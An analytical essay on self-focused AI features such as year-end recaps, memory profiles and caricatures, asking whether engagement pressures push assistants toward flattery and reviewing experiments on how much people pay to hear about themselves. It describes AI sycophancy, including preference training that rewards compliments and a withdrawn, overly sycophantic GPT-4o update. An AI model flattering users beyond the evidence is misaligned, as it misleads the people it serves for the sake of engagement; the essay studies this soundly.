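# Self-focused AI features, user engagement and the pull toward flattery

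## What self-focused AI features are, and the argument that they lead to flattery

A self-focused feature is one whose main output is about the user's own character, history, looks or abilities. AI assistants now offer several of these because they store a lot of information about their users. There is a simple argument that such features will spread and become flattering: people like to hear about themselves, companies build what people use, and people like praise best. The argument is plausible, but it depends on claims about human psychology and about how companies train and test their products, any of which could be wrong.

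The most familiar of these features is the year-end recap. At the end of 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users in several countries an optional summary of how they had used the assistant that year. Users needed a minimum level of activity and had to have switched on memory, the settings that let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, according to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*. The recap copied the format of Spotify's yearly listening summary. It gave each user an "archetype", a poem and awards with names such as "Creative Debugger" (eWeek, *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users*). Some users had already been asking ChatGPT to sum up their year before the official version existed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wrapped Is a Good Reminder to Check Your Settings*. People still make their own recaps. TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped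 promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın*, a Turkish news item from December 2026, describes a prompt that turns the year's chats into a list of interests, goals and turning points.

Blashki (2026), a Melbourne doctor, describes his own recap in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*. It counted 909 conversations and picked out three themes: his work on AI tools for family doctors, his teaching and writing on planetary health, and the creative things he did with his family. It also included a pixel-art picture titled "Still Life with Stethoscope and Hang Drum", which showed a laptop and a mug of peppermint tea but no face. Blashki found the recap accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict on him.

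According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can also ask the assistant what it remembers about them or open a written summary, which may leave things out. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* that since June 2026 the system behind that summary has merged past conversations into a changing profile of the user's preferences, goals and circumstances. The profile can contain guesses. Yildirim mentions a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT then stored the claim that the user liked Nirvana.

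Another self-focused feature is the generated portrait. In early 2026 people began uploading a photograph and asking for a caricature of themselves and their job "based on everything you know about me", the wording suggested in TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend*. The reporter's caricature showed books, coffee and two dogs, much like his own, playing outside the window. By March, CTV News' *The AI caricature trend comes with risks* (2026) was calling it the latest craze on social media.

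Fitness and mood trackers made a similar offer earlier. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on people and computers, notes that the makers of self-tracking devices promised to reveal users' "true self" through data. An AI assistant differs because it gives its interpretation in sentences, which can include praise.

### Personalised, self-focused, flattering, sycophantic

People often use these four words as if they meant much the same thing. They come apart quickly in particular cases.

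An answer is personalised if facts about the user shaped it, even if the answer isn't about the user. For example, an assistant that knows someone has a nut allergy might leave the almonds out of a cake recipe. Similarly, OpenAI says ChatGPT may use a person's dietary preferences to narrow a restaurant search. Most uses of memory are probably like this, so a rise in personalisation is weak evidence that assistants are talking about their users more.

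When an AI explains a user's blood test, it gives them self-relevant information, which means information about the person who receives it, whether or not it is welcome. If the result is high cholesterol, a good explanation will contain no flattery. When the user types in a list of symptoms beforehand, that is self-disclosure, which means telling others about oneself. The two often happen in the same chat, but a person could enjoy one without caring for the other.

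Blashki describes a case that falls between the recipe and blood test examples. He asked an assistant an ordinary clinical question about a child's rash and received a sensible answer, but the assistant then asked whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. This was not a self-focused feature, because the main output was medical. Still, the assistant had started talking about the user without being asked to, and this could become more common without any company announcing a new product.

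Self-focused output can also be unkind. In July 2026 a writer for Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT to mock him, and reported in Tom's Guide's *I finally let ChatGPT roast me* that it "absolutely destroyed" his personality, dating life and hobbies. A requested roast is about the user from start to finish, and people ask for it because it is rude. (Not every roast is as harsh as it sounds. One that teases a person for working too hard and caring too much is a compliment in costume.)

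Flattery is an assessment of the user that is more favourable than the evidence supports. It can happen without any self-focused feature, while the assistant is helping with a task. For example, an assistant asked to help with a weak business plan might call the plan brilliant and its author a natural founder.

How much praise is too much? Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to calculate it. They first score the praise in a reply, separating praise of the person ("you're brilliant") from praise of the process and praise of the outcome. They then estimate how much praise the situation warrants, a figure that rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that user. For each kind of praise,

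excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted),

so a reply that praises too little scores zero. A five-year-old who gets a simple sum right has earned some enthusiasm. An engineer who gets a simple sum right has not, even though "great work" contains no false statement about the sum.

The method works where someone can grade the contribution. A recap has nothing comparable to grade, because there is no answer key for whether a person's year made them a "Creative Debugger". A recap can also flatter without including anything false. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), communication researchers count selective omission of faults, along with exaggeration, as a common ingredient of flattery. A recap that lists a user's finished projects but omits the abandoned ones would fit that description.

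An author-swap test is a simpler way to check for flattery about work that a user submits. The tester submits the same work twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compares the assistant's assessments. If the assistant rates the work higher when the user claims it, the work itself can't explain the difference. The test does not detect an assistant that overpraises everyone equally.

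Sycophancy, the widest of these terms for bad behaviour, is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Flattery is one form of it. The everyday meaning is narrower. Merriam-Webster defines sycophancy as "obsequious flattery", and several other dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) add that the flatterer wants something in return. AI researchers have mostly used the word to mean agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the behaviours that earlier studies measured as sycophancy, none of which is praise: agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, and leaving the framing of a question unchallenged.

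A model can disagree with someone while praising them too much, or agree without praising them at all, as Vennemeyer and colleagues observe. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) therefore rates agreement and flattery separately, with a midpoint on the flattery scale for replies that neither criticise nor flatter. Other measures combine the two, so their scores can rise or fall with no change in flattery. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a classifier that assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, spoke frankly, and gave praise "proportional to the merit of ideas", according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026.

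A reply can also be warm without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves; the reply moves toward it; and that move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Sympathy for a person who has had a bad week meets the first two conditions but not the third. The rule is useful for conversations, but it fits recaps badly. A user who taps a button to see their year has, on a strict reading, expressed no view of themselves, so the rule would not count unearned praise in the recap as sycophancy, even though it would be flattery.

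### How companies measure use and train models

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, time spent or days active. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for instance, OpenAI tracks how often people on individual plans use ChatGPT and for what range of tasks. Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated interval, such as thirty days. A feature can raise engagement without raising retention. A recap, for example, might produce one very busy evening in December and no extra visits in January. A large user total, such as the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), does not establish retention either, because it can hold steady while some people leave and others replace them.

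To find out whether a change causes more use, companies run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what they do. If the groups are large enough, random assignment should make them alike in other respects, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce points to the change itself. A company may also set a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse if the change is to be released, even if the target metric improves. Complaints or a score for flattery could serve as guardrail metrics.

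Preference training happens earlier, while a company is still making the model. It trains the model to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate more highly. In a common version, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. This can produce flattery without anyone writing an instruction to flatter. If raters even slightly prefer answers that compliment the question, compliments will score a little better, and training will reinforce them along with everything else the raters liked.

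### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument has four premises:

1. People value information about themselves for its own sake.
2. People use an assistant more if it offers them such information.
3. Users prefer the flattering version of that information, and return to it.
4. Training and product decisions favour whatever raises use.

Therefore assistants will drift toward self-centred, flattering content.

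Drift here means a change over successive releases that nobody set as a goal, toward more unrequested talk about the user or more flattering talk. A company's decision to build and announce a recap is not drift. The conclusion has two halves that depend on different premises. The first, second and fourth premises predict more talk about users, and only the third introduces flattery. An assistant could therefore produce many accurate, rather dry reports on its users without flattering them, or say little about them but overpraise every business plan.

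If any of the four premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though it might still come true for some other reason. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. The premises are probably not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly doubts add up.

The first premise is about the intrinsic value of information, meaning what a person would give up to know something that changes no decision or outcome. Demand for blood tests is poor evidence for the premise because people want the results in order to get treated. Demand for an "archetype" is better evidence because people can do so little with one. To support the premise, an experiment should use real choices to measure willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to get something. It should also compare information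 about oneself with equally entertaining information about somebody else, because otherwise it may only be measuring curiosity.

Many people opened their recaps and shared their caricatures, but this is weak support for the second premise because it does not show that the features raised total use. OpenAI offered its recap only to people who already used ChatGPT a certain amount, so recap users would look like frequent users even if the recap had no effect. To support the premise, a study would need to compare similar people with and without the feature and find a gain in use that outlasts the novelty and does not simply replace other use.

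The third premise makes two claims, that people choose the flattering version and that they come back for it. Psychologists distinguish self-enhancement, the motive to receive favourable information about oneself, from self-verification, the motive to receive information that confirms what one already believes about oneself. Both motives favour praise when a person thinks highly of their own writing, but they conflict when the person thinks it is poor, and lavish praise may then sound wrong. The premise holds only if self-enhancement outweighs self-verification often enough, among enough users, and continues to do so after they have noticed that the assistant praises everything.

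The last premise is about companies. It holds only if the people who train and release models look at use, or at ratings that rise and fall with it, if flattery changes those numbers noticeably, and if nothing else outweighs them. A guardrail metric could block a release. So could written rules, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave and forbids personalisation from overriding any principle above the level it calls "guideline". Loud objections from users could also outweigh the numbers. The premise has to explain both why OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that it later called "noticeably more sycophantic", in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and why it began to withdraw the update three days later, after users objected.

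## What people give up to talk about themselves or to be told about themselves

The first premise is that people value information about themselves for its own sake. Observing everyday life won't settle whether this is true, because talking about oneself and learning about oneself are also useful. People spend 30 to 40 percent of their speaking time on their own opinions and experiences, according to Scientific American's *Our Own Words Enchant Us*, but someone who mentions a bad back to a colleague may get help carrying the printer. Similarly, a man who learns that he interrupts people can try to stop. These uses give the talk and the information instrumental value. The premise is about intrinsic value, which is the value that remains without such uses.

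Experimenters look for that remainder by measuring how much money people will give up for it. The best-known experiment of this type tests how much people value talking about themselves, whereas a ChatGPT recap tells users about themselves. A person could love talking about themselves and have no interest in anyone's reply, so the experiment doesn't show that people value being told about themselves.

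### Giving up money to talk about oneself

Tamir and Mitchell (2012), in *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding*, reported five studies, some using brain scans and some using small payments. *Sharing Opinions Feels at Least as Good as Earning Money*, by Bushwick, describes the choice task. Participants repeatedly chose whether to give their own opinion, judge someone else's opinion or answer a true-or-false question, and the pay for each option varied. The questions were light, such as whether a person liked mushrooms on pizza, and the other person was sometimes Barack Obama.

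The participants chose between questions that paid different amounts, and they gave up between 17 and 25 percent of their potential earnings to answer questions about themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The New Republic.

The researchers worked out a price from such choices by finding what psychologists call the point of subjective equivalence, the difference in pay at which a person is equally likely to choose either option. Suppose a participant always picks the question about herself when the pay is equal, always picks the question about Obama when it pays three cents more, and picks each equally often when the Obama question pays one cent more. Each chance to talk about herself is then worth one cent to her.

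Participants gave up tiny sums. The New Republic gives the averages as 63 cents "in one trial" and 54 cents in another. Psychologists usually use "trial" to mean a single choice, but the most a choice paid was four cents, so these figures must be totals for a whole experiment. Even at four cents per choice, a participant would have needed at least sixteen choices to lose 63 cents. If these totals are the same losses as the 17 to 25 percent, the most a participant could have earned was between two and four dollars.

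The participants might have been avoiding work. Knowing whether you like mushrooms takes no effort, while guessing Obama's view of them takes a little thought, and a person might pay a cent to skip it. The true-or-false questions don't rule this out, because they could also be harder than questions about oneself.

Two further studies, which separated thinking about oneself from telling someone, make the sceptic's explanation less convincing. In one, participants brought a friend or relative, who waited in the next room while the participant answered questions in the scanner. The companion saw some answers in real time, and nobody saw the rest, including the researchers. Questions about the self produced more activity in reward-related regions than questions about other people, and shared answers produced more than private ones, according to Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Everybody's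 Favorite Topic*. The two effects added up, so sharing answers about oneself produced the most activity.

Participants similarly gave up some money "merely to introspect about the self", according to a passage from the paper quoted in HealthDay's *Self-Disclosure Linked to Activation of Reward in Brain*, and they gave up more when they knew someone would receive their thoughts. *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Egocentric Influence* (Tamir, 2014) likewise concluded that the self and the disclosure each added value independently. Effort can't easily explain the value of disclosure, because a question about mushrooms is just as easy to answer whether or not a friend next door will see the answer.

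When people give up money to share their own opinions, part of what they value may be having an audience rather than talking about themselves. Tamir, Zaki and Mitchell (2015), in *Informing others is associated with behavioral and neural signatures of value*, found that people gave up money to inform others even when doing so neither improved their reputation nor brought the recipients any material benefit.

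These results support the first premise less than they seem to, because participants in the choice task learned nothing new about themselves. They answered questions whose answers they already knew, such as whether they liked mushrooms. At most, the experiments show that people will give up a little for a chance to think about themselves. That is relevant to self-focused features, since recaps and conversations with an assistant both offer that chance, but the experiments don't show whether people want the information in a recap.

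### What the brain scans add

Much of the excitement about the 2012 paper came from its brain scans. According to NEJM Clinician, 78 participants alternated between giving their own opinions and judging those of others, and 117 alternated between describing their own personality and that of the US President. Giving their own opinions produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that also responds to food and money. In these studies, the ventral tegmental area, another region in the same dopamine system, was also more active when participants focused on themselves. The Star Tribune wrote that talking about ourselves "triggers the same sensation of pleasure in the brain as food or money".

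The scanner measured changes in blood flow, so it could not show directly that the participants felt pleasure. That conclusion depends on a further argument: pleasure activates this region, this region was active, so the participants felt pleasure. Neuroscientists call this a reverse inference, and it is weaker the more often the region is active when people feel no pleasure.

Some invented numbers make the dependence clear. Suppose the region responds in 80 percent of the tasks that people enjoy and in 40 percent of the tasks that they don't, and suppose that before the scan the chance that people enjoy self-disclosure is even. By Bayes' rule, the chance after seeing activity is

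(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

The scan is some evidence of pleasure, but it is far from a measurement of it. If the region responded in only 10 percent of the tasks that people don't enjoy, the same scan would raise the chance that the person enjoyed the task to 89 percent.

The region probably responds to more than enjoyment. Moore (2015) explains in *Sharing All the Way to the Bank* that "reward" covers learning, wanting and liking, and that researchers have mostly studied learning because it is the easiest to measure. Dopamine neurons that connect to the nucleus accumbens fire in bursts when a reward is better than expected, but not when the animal has fully predicted the reward, even if it is large. Their firing therefore tracks surprise about rewards more closely than enjoyment. Moore also notes that when a task involves both the self and value, a scan can't separate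 the two, so either one could be producing the whole pattern.

Del Pinal and a co-author defend reverse inference as a way to help researchers choose between competing hypotheses about how the mind does something. The scans seem to do that here. Reward-related regions responded more when a friend was listening, which makes sense if people value being heard. There would be no obvious reason for it if people chose questions about themselves only because they were easy. The scans therefore make it somewhat more likely that people value being heard, though they don't show how self-disclosure feels.

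The follow-up work mostly extends the original finding rather than repeating it. Besides the 2015 experiments on informing others, Moore's scans compared thinking about oneself in private, sharing with a parent and sharing with a friend. Each produced a distinct pattern of activity. Who is listening evidently makes a difference, so results obtained with friends and relatives may not carry over to a chatbot.

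The money people gave up is better evidence for the premise than the blood flow measurements, because the premise is about what people would give up. But giving up money doesn't prove that they felt pleasure, since people also pay to relieve discomfort, such as an itch.

### Paying to be told

Wang and Ma (2020), in *Oxytocin facilitates valence-dependent valuation of social evaluation of the self*, came much closer to testing the premise by asking young men in China to choose between money and finding out how somebody or something had judged them.

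Each man first supplied a photograph and an essay about his personality, likes, dislikes and hobbies. The researchers asked his permission either to show this material to other people or to feed it to a computer program that analysed text and faces. He returned about four days later for the main task. On each turn he saw a trait word, such as "handsome", "responsible", "lazy" or "greedy", and the source of the evaluation, either a stranger, whose face was shown, or the program. He then had four seconds to choose whether to learn his score on that trait.

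Each option came with a payment in tokens, which the researchers later exchanged for cash. Half of the 126 choices were about favourable traits and half about unfavourable ones. Knowing paid between three tokens less and three tokens more than not knowing, and the seven possible differences came up equally often. A participant who cared only about tokens would therefore choose knowing over not knowing about half the time.

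In the first experiment, strangers evaluated 36 men, and the men chose to know the evaluation 64 percent of the time. When knowing paid no more than not knowing, they still chose it 43 percent of the time. Wang and Ma call these decisions "costly-to-know", which is slightly too broad because the pay was equal in a quarter of them. Together, the two percentages imply that the men chose to know roughly 91 percent of the time when knowing paid more. In the remaining 9 percent or so, they turned down both the extra tokens and the evaluation. Some of these refusals were probably mistakes, and some may have come from men who preferred not to know.

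A separate group of 36 men made the same choices about evaluations from the computer program. They chose to know 67 percent of the time, and 47 percent when doing so paid no extra.

To estimate how much pay each man would give up to know an evaluation, Wang and Ma drew a curve of how often he chose to know at each difference in pay and found where it crossed 50 percent. On average, the men valued knowing a stranger's evaluation at 0.79 tokens and the program's at 0.84. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 0.54 to 1.04 tokens for strangers and 0.44 to 1.17 for the program, so there is no sign that the men valued one source more than the other overall.

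### How the choice model gives a price

Wang and Ma also fitted a model of each man's choices. Its core is a single equation:

ΔV = αΔm + βΔe

Here ΔV is how much more the man values the option on the left of the screen than the one on the right, and Δm is how many more tokens the left option pays. Δe is 1 if the left option is "know" and −1 if it is "don't know". The weight α is how much he cares about a token. The weight β, which Wang and Ma call "unknown aversion", is how much he dislikes not knowing, and it is negative if he would rather not know.

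The price of knowing follows in two steps. Put "know" on the left, so that Δe = 1 and ΔV = αΔm + β. The man is indifferent when ΔV = 0, which happens when

Δm = −β/α.

He will therefore give up at most β/α tokens to know, the amount at which he is indifferent between knowing and not knowing. For example, a hypothetical man with α = 0.4 and β = 0.3 would give up at most 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 tokens. Doubling β or halving α would double this amount, so a man may seem eager for feedback simply because he doesn't care much about tokens.

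Real people aren't perfectly consistent, so the model converts ΔV into a probability:

P(choose left) = (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−γΔV)) + ε

The parameter γ sets how sharply the invented man's choices respond to value, and ε allows for choices unrelated to value, such as pressing the wrong key. With γ = 5 and ε = 0.02, he chooses to know roughly 80 percent of the time when the pay is equal, 50 percent when knowing costs 0.75 tokens, and 38 percent when it costs one token.

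The fitted model correctly predicted about 88 percent of the real choices in each of the first two experiments. For evaluations by strangers, the best version used separate values of β for favourable traits (0.35 on average) and unfavourable ones (0.23). Of the 36 men, 35 had a positive β for favourable traits, but ten had no positive β for unfavourable ones, so those ten wouldn't give up anything to hear a stranger's opinion of their faults. For evaluations by the program, one β was enough, averaging 0.32.

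### People and computers as judges

Wang and Ma repeated both conditions online with 208 men, 98 judged by people and 110 by the program. Both times, the men paid more to hear about favourable traits only when people did the judging. The table gives the average price of knowing, in tokens.

| Who evaluated | Experiment | Favourable traits | Unfavourable traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Laboratory | 1.06 | 0.57 |
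| Computer program | Laboratory | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Strangers | Online | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Computer program | Online | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A man who asks for his score on a favourable trait such as "handsome" may get a low one, and a low score on an unfavourable trait such as "lazy" is good news. But Wang and Ma analysed only the traits that each man thought fitted him comparatively well, so the unfavourable traits in the table are faults that he more or less admitted to and probably expected to hear confirmed.

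The gap looks solid, but its source is less clear, because the two rounds differ somewhat on whether people pay extra for praise or pay less for criticism. In the laboratory, people paid about 0.2 tokens more for strangers' evaluations than for the program's on favourable traits, and about 0.2 less on unfavourable ones. Online, nearly all of the gap came from favourable traits, where people paid 0.7 tokens more for strangers' evaluations.

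Wang and Ma suggest that the men wanted an accurate picture of themselves from the program and a pleasant public image from other people, and that criticism from people threatens rejection. Their questionnaire fits only half of this. When the men imagined being evaluated, they expected praise to feel better if it came from a person, but criticism to feel about equally bad from either source. The questionnaire also shows why it is useful to measure real choices. When asked how much they would like to know if it cost nothing, the men said they wanted evaluations from people more, yet the two groups had paid nearly the same.

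A recap comes from a program, so the rows for the computer program may apply to it. They suggest that people will give up something to hear a machine's opinion of them, and about as much to hear about their faults as about their strengths. But the program in the experiment returned rating scores, while a chat assistant writes whole sentences, remembers earlier conversations and can sound pleased for its user. People may react to it more as they do to another person, and then the rows for strangers would be the better guide. We can't tell from the experiments which rows fit a chat assistant better.

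Wang and Ma were mainly interested in oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour. They gave 56 men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, in separate sessions. With the placebo, the men valued hearing strangers' evaluations of them at 0.86 tokens for favourable traits and 0.63 for unfavourable ones, broadly in line with the earlier results. Oxytocin lowered the value for unfavourable traits to about a third of a token, too little to distinguish from zero. With the placebo, men who scored higher on a depression questionnaire placed less value on hearing about their favourable traits, so an average price can hide users who want the feature much less than others do.

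None of this completely isolates intrinsic value. The men knew they would get their evaluations after the experiment, so the scores couldn't help them earn more tokens, but they could still use the scores afterwards. Wang and Ma describe feedback as a guide to future behaviour and to managing one's reputation. The laboratory experiments recruited only single men, aged about 22 on average, who might have had practical reasons to want to know whether strangers found them handsome or romantic.

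### Asking people for a bid

A researcher can ask people for a price directly instead of inferring it from a hundred small choices, but people have little reason to answer carefully. They will name a low figure if they expect to pay what they say, and may name a high one to seem interested if they pay nothing.

Economists avoid this problem with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The participant states the most they would pay for the information, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the stated amount, the participant pays the drawn price and gets the information. If the price is higher, they pay nothing and don't get the information. Because the stated amount affects whether they buy but not the price they pay, the best strategy is to state their true value.

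To see why, suppose that a personality report is worth 50 cents to someone and that every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely. If v is the value and b is the bid, the average gain in cents is

(vb − b²/2) / 100,

which is largest when b = v. An honest bid of 50 gives an average gain of 12.5 cents. Bidding 80 cuts it to 8, because the person sometimes has to pay 70 cents for something worth 50. Bidding 30 cuts it to 10.5, because they miss some bargains. A common variant replaces the bid with a list of prices. The participant says yes or no to each, and the researcher carries out one of the answers at random.

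In *Gender and Preferences for Performance Feedback*, Coffman and Klinowski (2024) used incentivised choices to study demand for information about one's own performance, which matters at school and at work. Such choices are more credible evidence of demand than survey answers, since anyone can claim to welcome feedback. But they don't show that people want feedback for its own sake, because it also has practical uses. A person who learns that they did badly in a test can study more, apply for a different job or stop boasting. To measure only the intrinsic demand, a researcher would have to sell feedback on a task that participants will never do again and a skill they don't otherwise need, and even then some participants would find a use for the feedback.

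The bidding procedure is also hard to explain, and a participant who treats it like an ordinary auction may bid too little. Wang and Ma's method is simpler for participants, because they only choose between two options. Wang and Ma also offered payments for both options, so that knowing wouldn't always feel like a loss, or not knowing like a saving. In the online experiment, they added choices in which both options lost money, and the results were much the same.

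### How much of this is plain curiosity?

People pay for useless information that has nothing to do with their character. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett and colleagues, 2016), 80 participants could pay to learn early whether they had won a lottery. They paid even though the news changed neither the odds nor the prize, and they would find out soon anyway. A model in which they disliked staying uncertain for longer explained their behaviour well.

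That is uncomfortably close to the "unknown aversion" in Wang and Ma's model. Someone who learns that a program has scored them on "immature" may want to know the score for the same reason they want to know how a lottery turned out. The lottery result was somewhat related to the self, since it concerned the participant's own winnings, but it didn't describe what sort of person they were.

To separate curiosity about oneself from curiosity in general, an experiment would need the same people to make the same choices about somebody else. Suppose a man will give up 0.8 tokens to learn how a program rated him and 0.6 to learn how it rated a stranger whose photograph he has seen. Only the difference of 0.2 tokens would reflect a special interest in himself. Wang and Ma's experiments didn't include this comparison, and prices from the lottery study can't replace it because the stakes and the people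 were different.

Some of their results count against a pure curiosity explanation. If the men had only disliked uncertainty, they should have paid the same to learn a stranger's judgments of their good and bad traits, unless they happened to be more uncertain about the good ones. They paid different amounts, so they seem to have cared about what they would hear. When the program was the judge, which is the condition most like an AI recap, they paid the same for both kinds of trait, as they would have out of general curiosity. That condition therefore gives the weakest evidence that information about the self has a special appeal.

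Tamir and Mitchell found that people preferred talking about themselves to talking about others, but they didn't test being told about oneself. The other experiment did, but without comparing it to being told about other people. I can only guess at the result of that comparison, but given both findings, it seems unlikely that people have no preference at all for hearing about themselves.

### From tokens to subscriptions

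Participants gave up 17 to 25 percent of their earnings, but the total was only a few dollars, so the percentage is weak evidence of a serious sacrifice. As Timothy Noah wrote of four cents in The New Republic, "you can't buy anything with it". Someone who gives up one cent out of four to avoid a dull question about Obama would not necessarily give up $25 out of $100. With so little money at stake, people may simply be paying to make a laboratory session less boring.

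The price in Wang and Ma's experiments may be lower than it looks because of how the men were paid. Each man received a show-up fee plus his earnings from just two choices drawn at random. This common method works well if the draw also decides which information the person gets. But if the men expected to hear every evaluation they had asked for, giving up one token on a choice cost them, on average, only 2/126 of a token, because the choice would probably never count. The average price would then shrink from 0.79 tokens to about 0.013. The men may not have thought this way, and many people treat each choice as if it were the real one. Still, the figure is best read as evidence that the men wanted to hear the evaluations, not as a measure of how much they would pay for them.

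The samples are also narrow. The volunteers in the 2012 scans were between 18 and 27. Wang and Ma recruited 375 men in all, mostly in their early twenties, through online advertisements and campus flyers. They expected women to place more value on positive evaluations and less on negative ones, but didn't test this. People who sign up to have strangers rate their photograph may also be more eager than most to hear the result.

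The men in Wang and Ma's first two experiments made all their choices in one session, about scores they had never seen. But a subscriber to an AI assistant pays every month, and by the third recap may have a fair idea of what it will contain. If much of the demand comes from a wish to end uncertainty, it should fall as the answers become predictable, but if it comes from enjoying attention, it might last. One session can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to build the feature.

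A subscription to an assistant also covers help with code, recipes and tax forms, so neither the fee people pay nor the sum they would accept to give up the assistant measures how much they value the talk about themselves. A more informative experiment would let users choose between a small credit on their next bill and a personal report, with a report on some other person or subject as the comparison. It would repeat the offer for several months.

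## Whether people want praise, confirmation or correction

If people will give up money to hear about themselves, they may want praise, agreement with what they already think, or information they didn't have. Only a desire for praise supports the third premise, that users prefer the flattering version.

### One writer and three scores

Suppose a woman thinks she is a mediocre writer and rates her prose 50 out of 100. Three readers score one of her short stories 80, 50 and 20.

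Suppose a woman scores herself 50, and three readers score her 20, 50 and 80. If self-enhancement drives her, she likes the 80 best and goes back to the reader who gave it. If self-verification drives her, she likes the 50 best. The 80 and the 20 then bother her mostly because either would mean that she doesn't know herself as well as she thought. The reader who gave her 80 may also expect another 80 next month. But if she mainly wants to learn about herself, the 50 interests her least because it tells her so little. She would rather talk to a reader who gave her 20 or 80, if that reader seemed competent, and she would care more about the reasons than the number.

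Psychologists separate the wish for praise from the wish for confirmation by studying people with a low opinion of themselves, or the weak spots of people who otherwise think well of themselves. In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) pooled the results of such studies and expressed the strength of each motive as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

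| What the studies measured | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| How people felt about feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| How they judged it, for example its accuracy | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Which feedback or evaluator they chose | 0.22 | 0.25 |

So the writer would probably enjoy the 80 but doubt it. Her choice of reader matters most for the third premise, but it is harder to predict because the two motives are almost equally strong in the last row.

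The contrast between feelings and judgments may also be less clear than the table suggests. *Consistency over flattery* argues that it is too early to conclude that feelings mostly follow praise, because earlier research relied on what people said they felt.

### Paying to retake a test

The table does not include the wish to learn about oneself. *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, a 2025 preprint, presents evidence for this wish from five experiments with 266 participants. The researchers had expected people to value confirmation most, but found nearly the opposite.

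In Study 1, 58 psychology students in Israel rated themselves from 0 to 100 on a list of traits. About a week later, they filled in a three-question questionnaire on each of 16 of these traits and saw a score for each one. The researchers had made up the scores, setting some close to the student's own rating and others about 30 points above or below it.

The researchers told the students that they would retake a third of the questionnaires at the end and could influence which ones. For each questionnaire, a student moved a slider between "do not want to retake" and "want to retake". Leaving it in the middle, at "do not care", earned 0.7 shekels, or about 20 US cents. Moving it all the way to either end earned 0.2 shekels, so students gave up money to express any preference.

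The students gave up an average of 15.7 percent of the possible bonus to retake questionnaires that had scored them too low, and 5.8 percent to retake those that had scored them too high. That is about three cents and one cent per questionnaire. They also gave up money to avoid questionnaires that had agreed with them: 15 percent when the agreement was about a trait on which they rated themselves very highly, and 6.9 percent when it was about a middling one. (They had to retake a third of the questionnaires in any case, so avoiding some and seeking out others may be largely the same preference, recorded twice.)

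On these results, the writer would pay most to go back to the reader who gave her 20, but she might go back to argue rather than to listen. The preprint acknowledges that students who wanted to retake a questionnaire may have wanted a chance to overturn a score they thought was wrong. They did doubt the scores that were too low, rating their accuracy at about 30 out of 100, compared with 46 for scores that were too high and 90 for scores that confirmed a high opinion of themselves. Someone who believes that an examiner misread her paper will ask for a new mark without being curious about herself. A student also can't learn much about herself from answering the same three questions again.

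Study 2 strengthens this suspicion. It tested 59 students and included negative traits such as selfishness, so a score could be insulting by being too high. On a scale from −100 (avoid) to 100 (retake), the students' wish to retake averaged 17.5 when the score on a positive trait was too low and 8.6 when the score on a negative trait was too high. When the mistake was in their favour, the averages were 4.3 and 2.5, too small to distinguish from zero. This is how people would behave if they wanted to correct insults and let compliments stand. Curiosity could produce the same pattern, though, because the insulting scores also seemed less accurate and may have been more surprising.

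Study 3 removed the chance to correct anything. For each of 42 traits, 50 students chose whether to receive their own rating or a score from what the researchers described as a validated algorithm after the experiment. They chose the algorithm 89 percent of the time when both options paid the same, and 74 percent of the time when it paid 0.5 shekels (about 14 cents) less. They also moved the mouse in a straighter path when choosing the algorithm, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less inner conflict.

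Study 3 answers part of the objection, because a wish to retake a test can't explain these choices. But the alternative to the algorithm was nearly worthless, since students would only have seen the ratings they had entered earlier in the same session, which would confirm nothing. A student who wanted confirmation would pick the algorithm, because its agreement would mean something, and so would a student who hoped for a compliment. Study 3 therefore shows that people prefer an outside opinion to seeing their own again, even at a small cost. To show that people want to be contradicted, the researchers would have needed to offer two equally credible algorithms, one that tended to agree with the student and one that didn't.

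### Whether it matters that the judge is a machine

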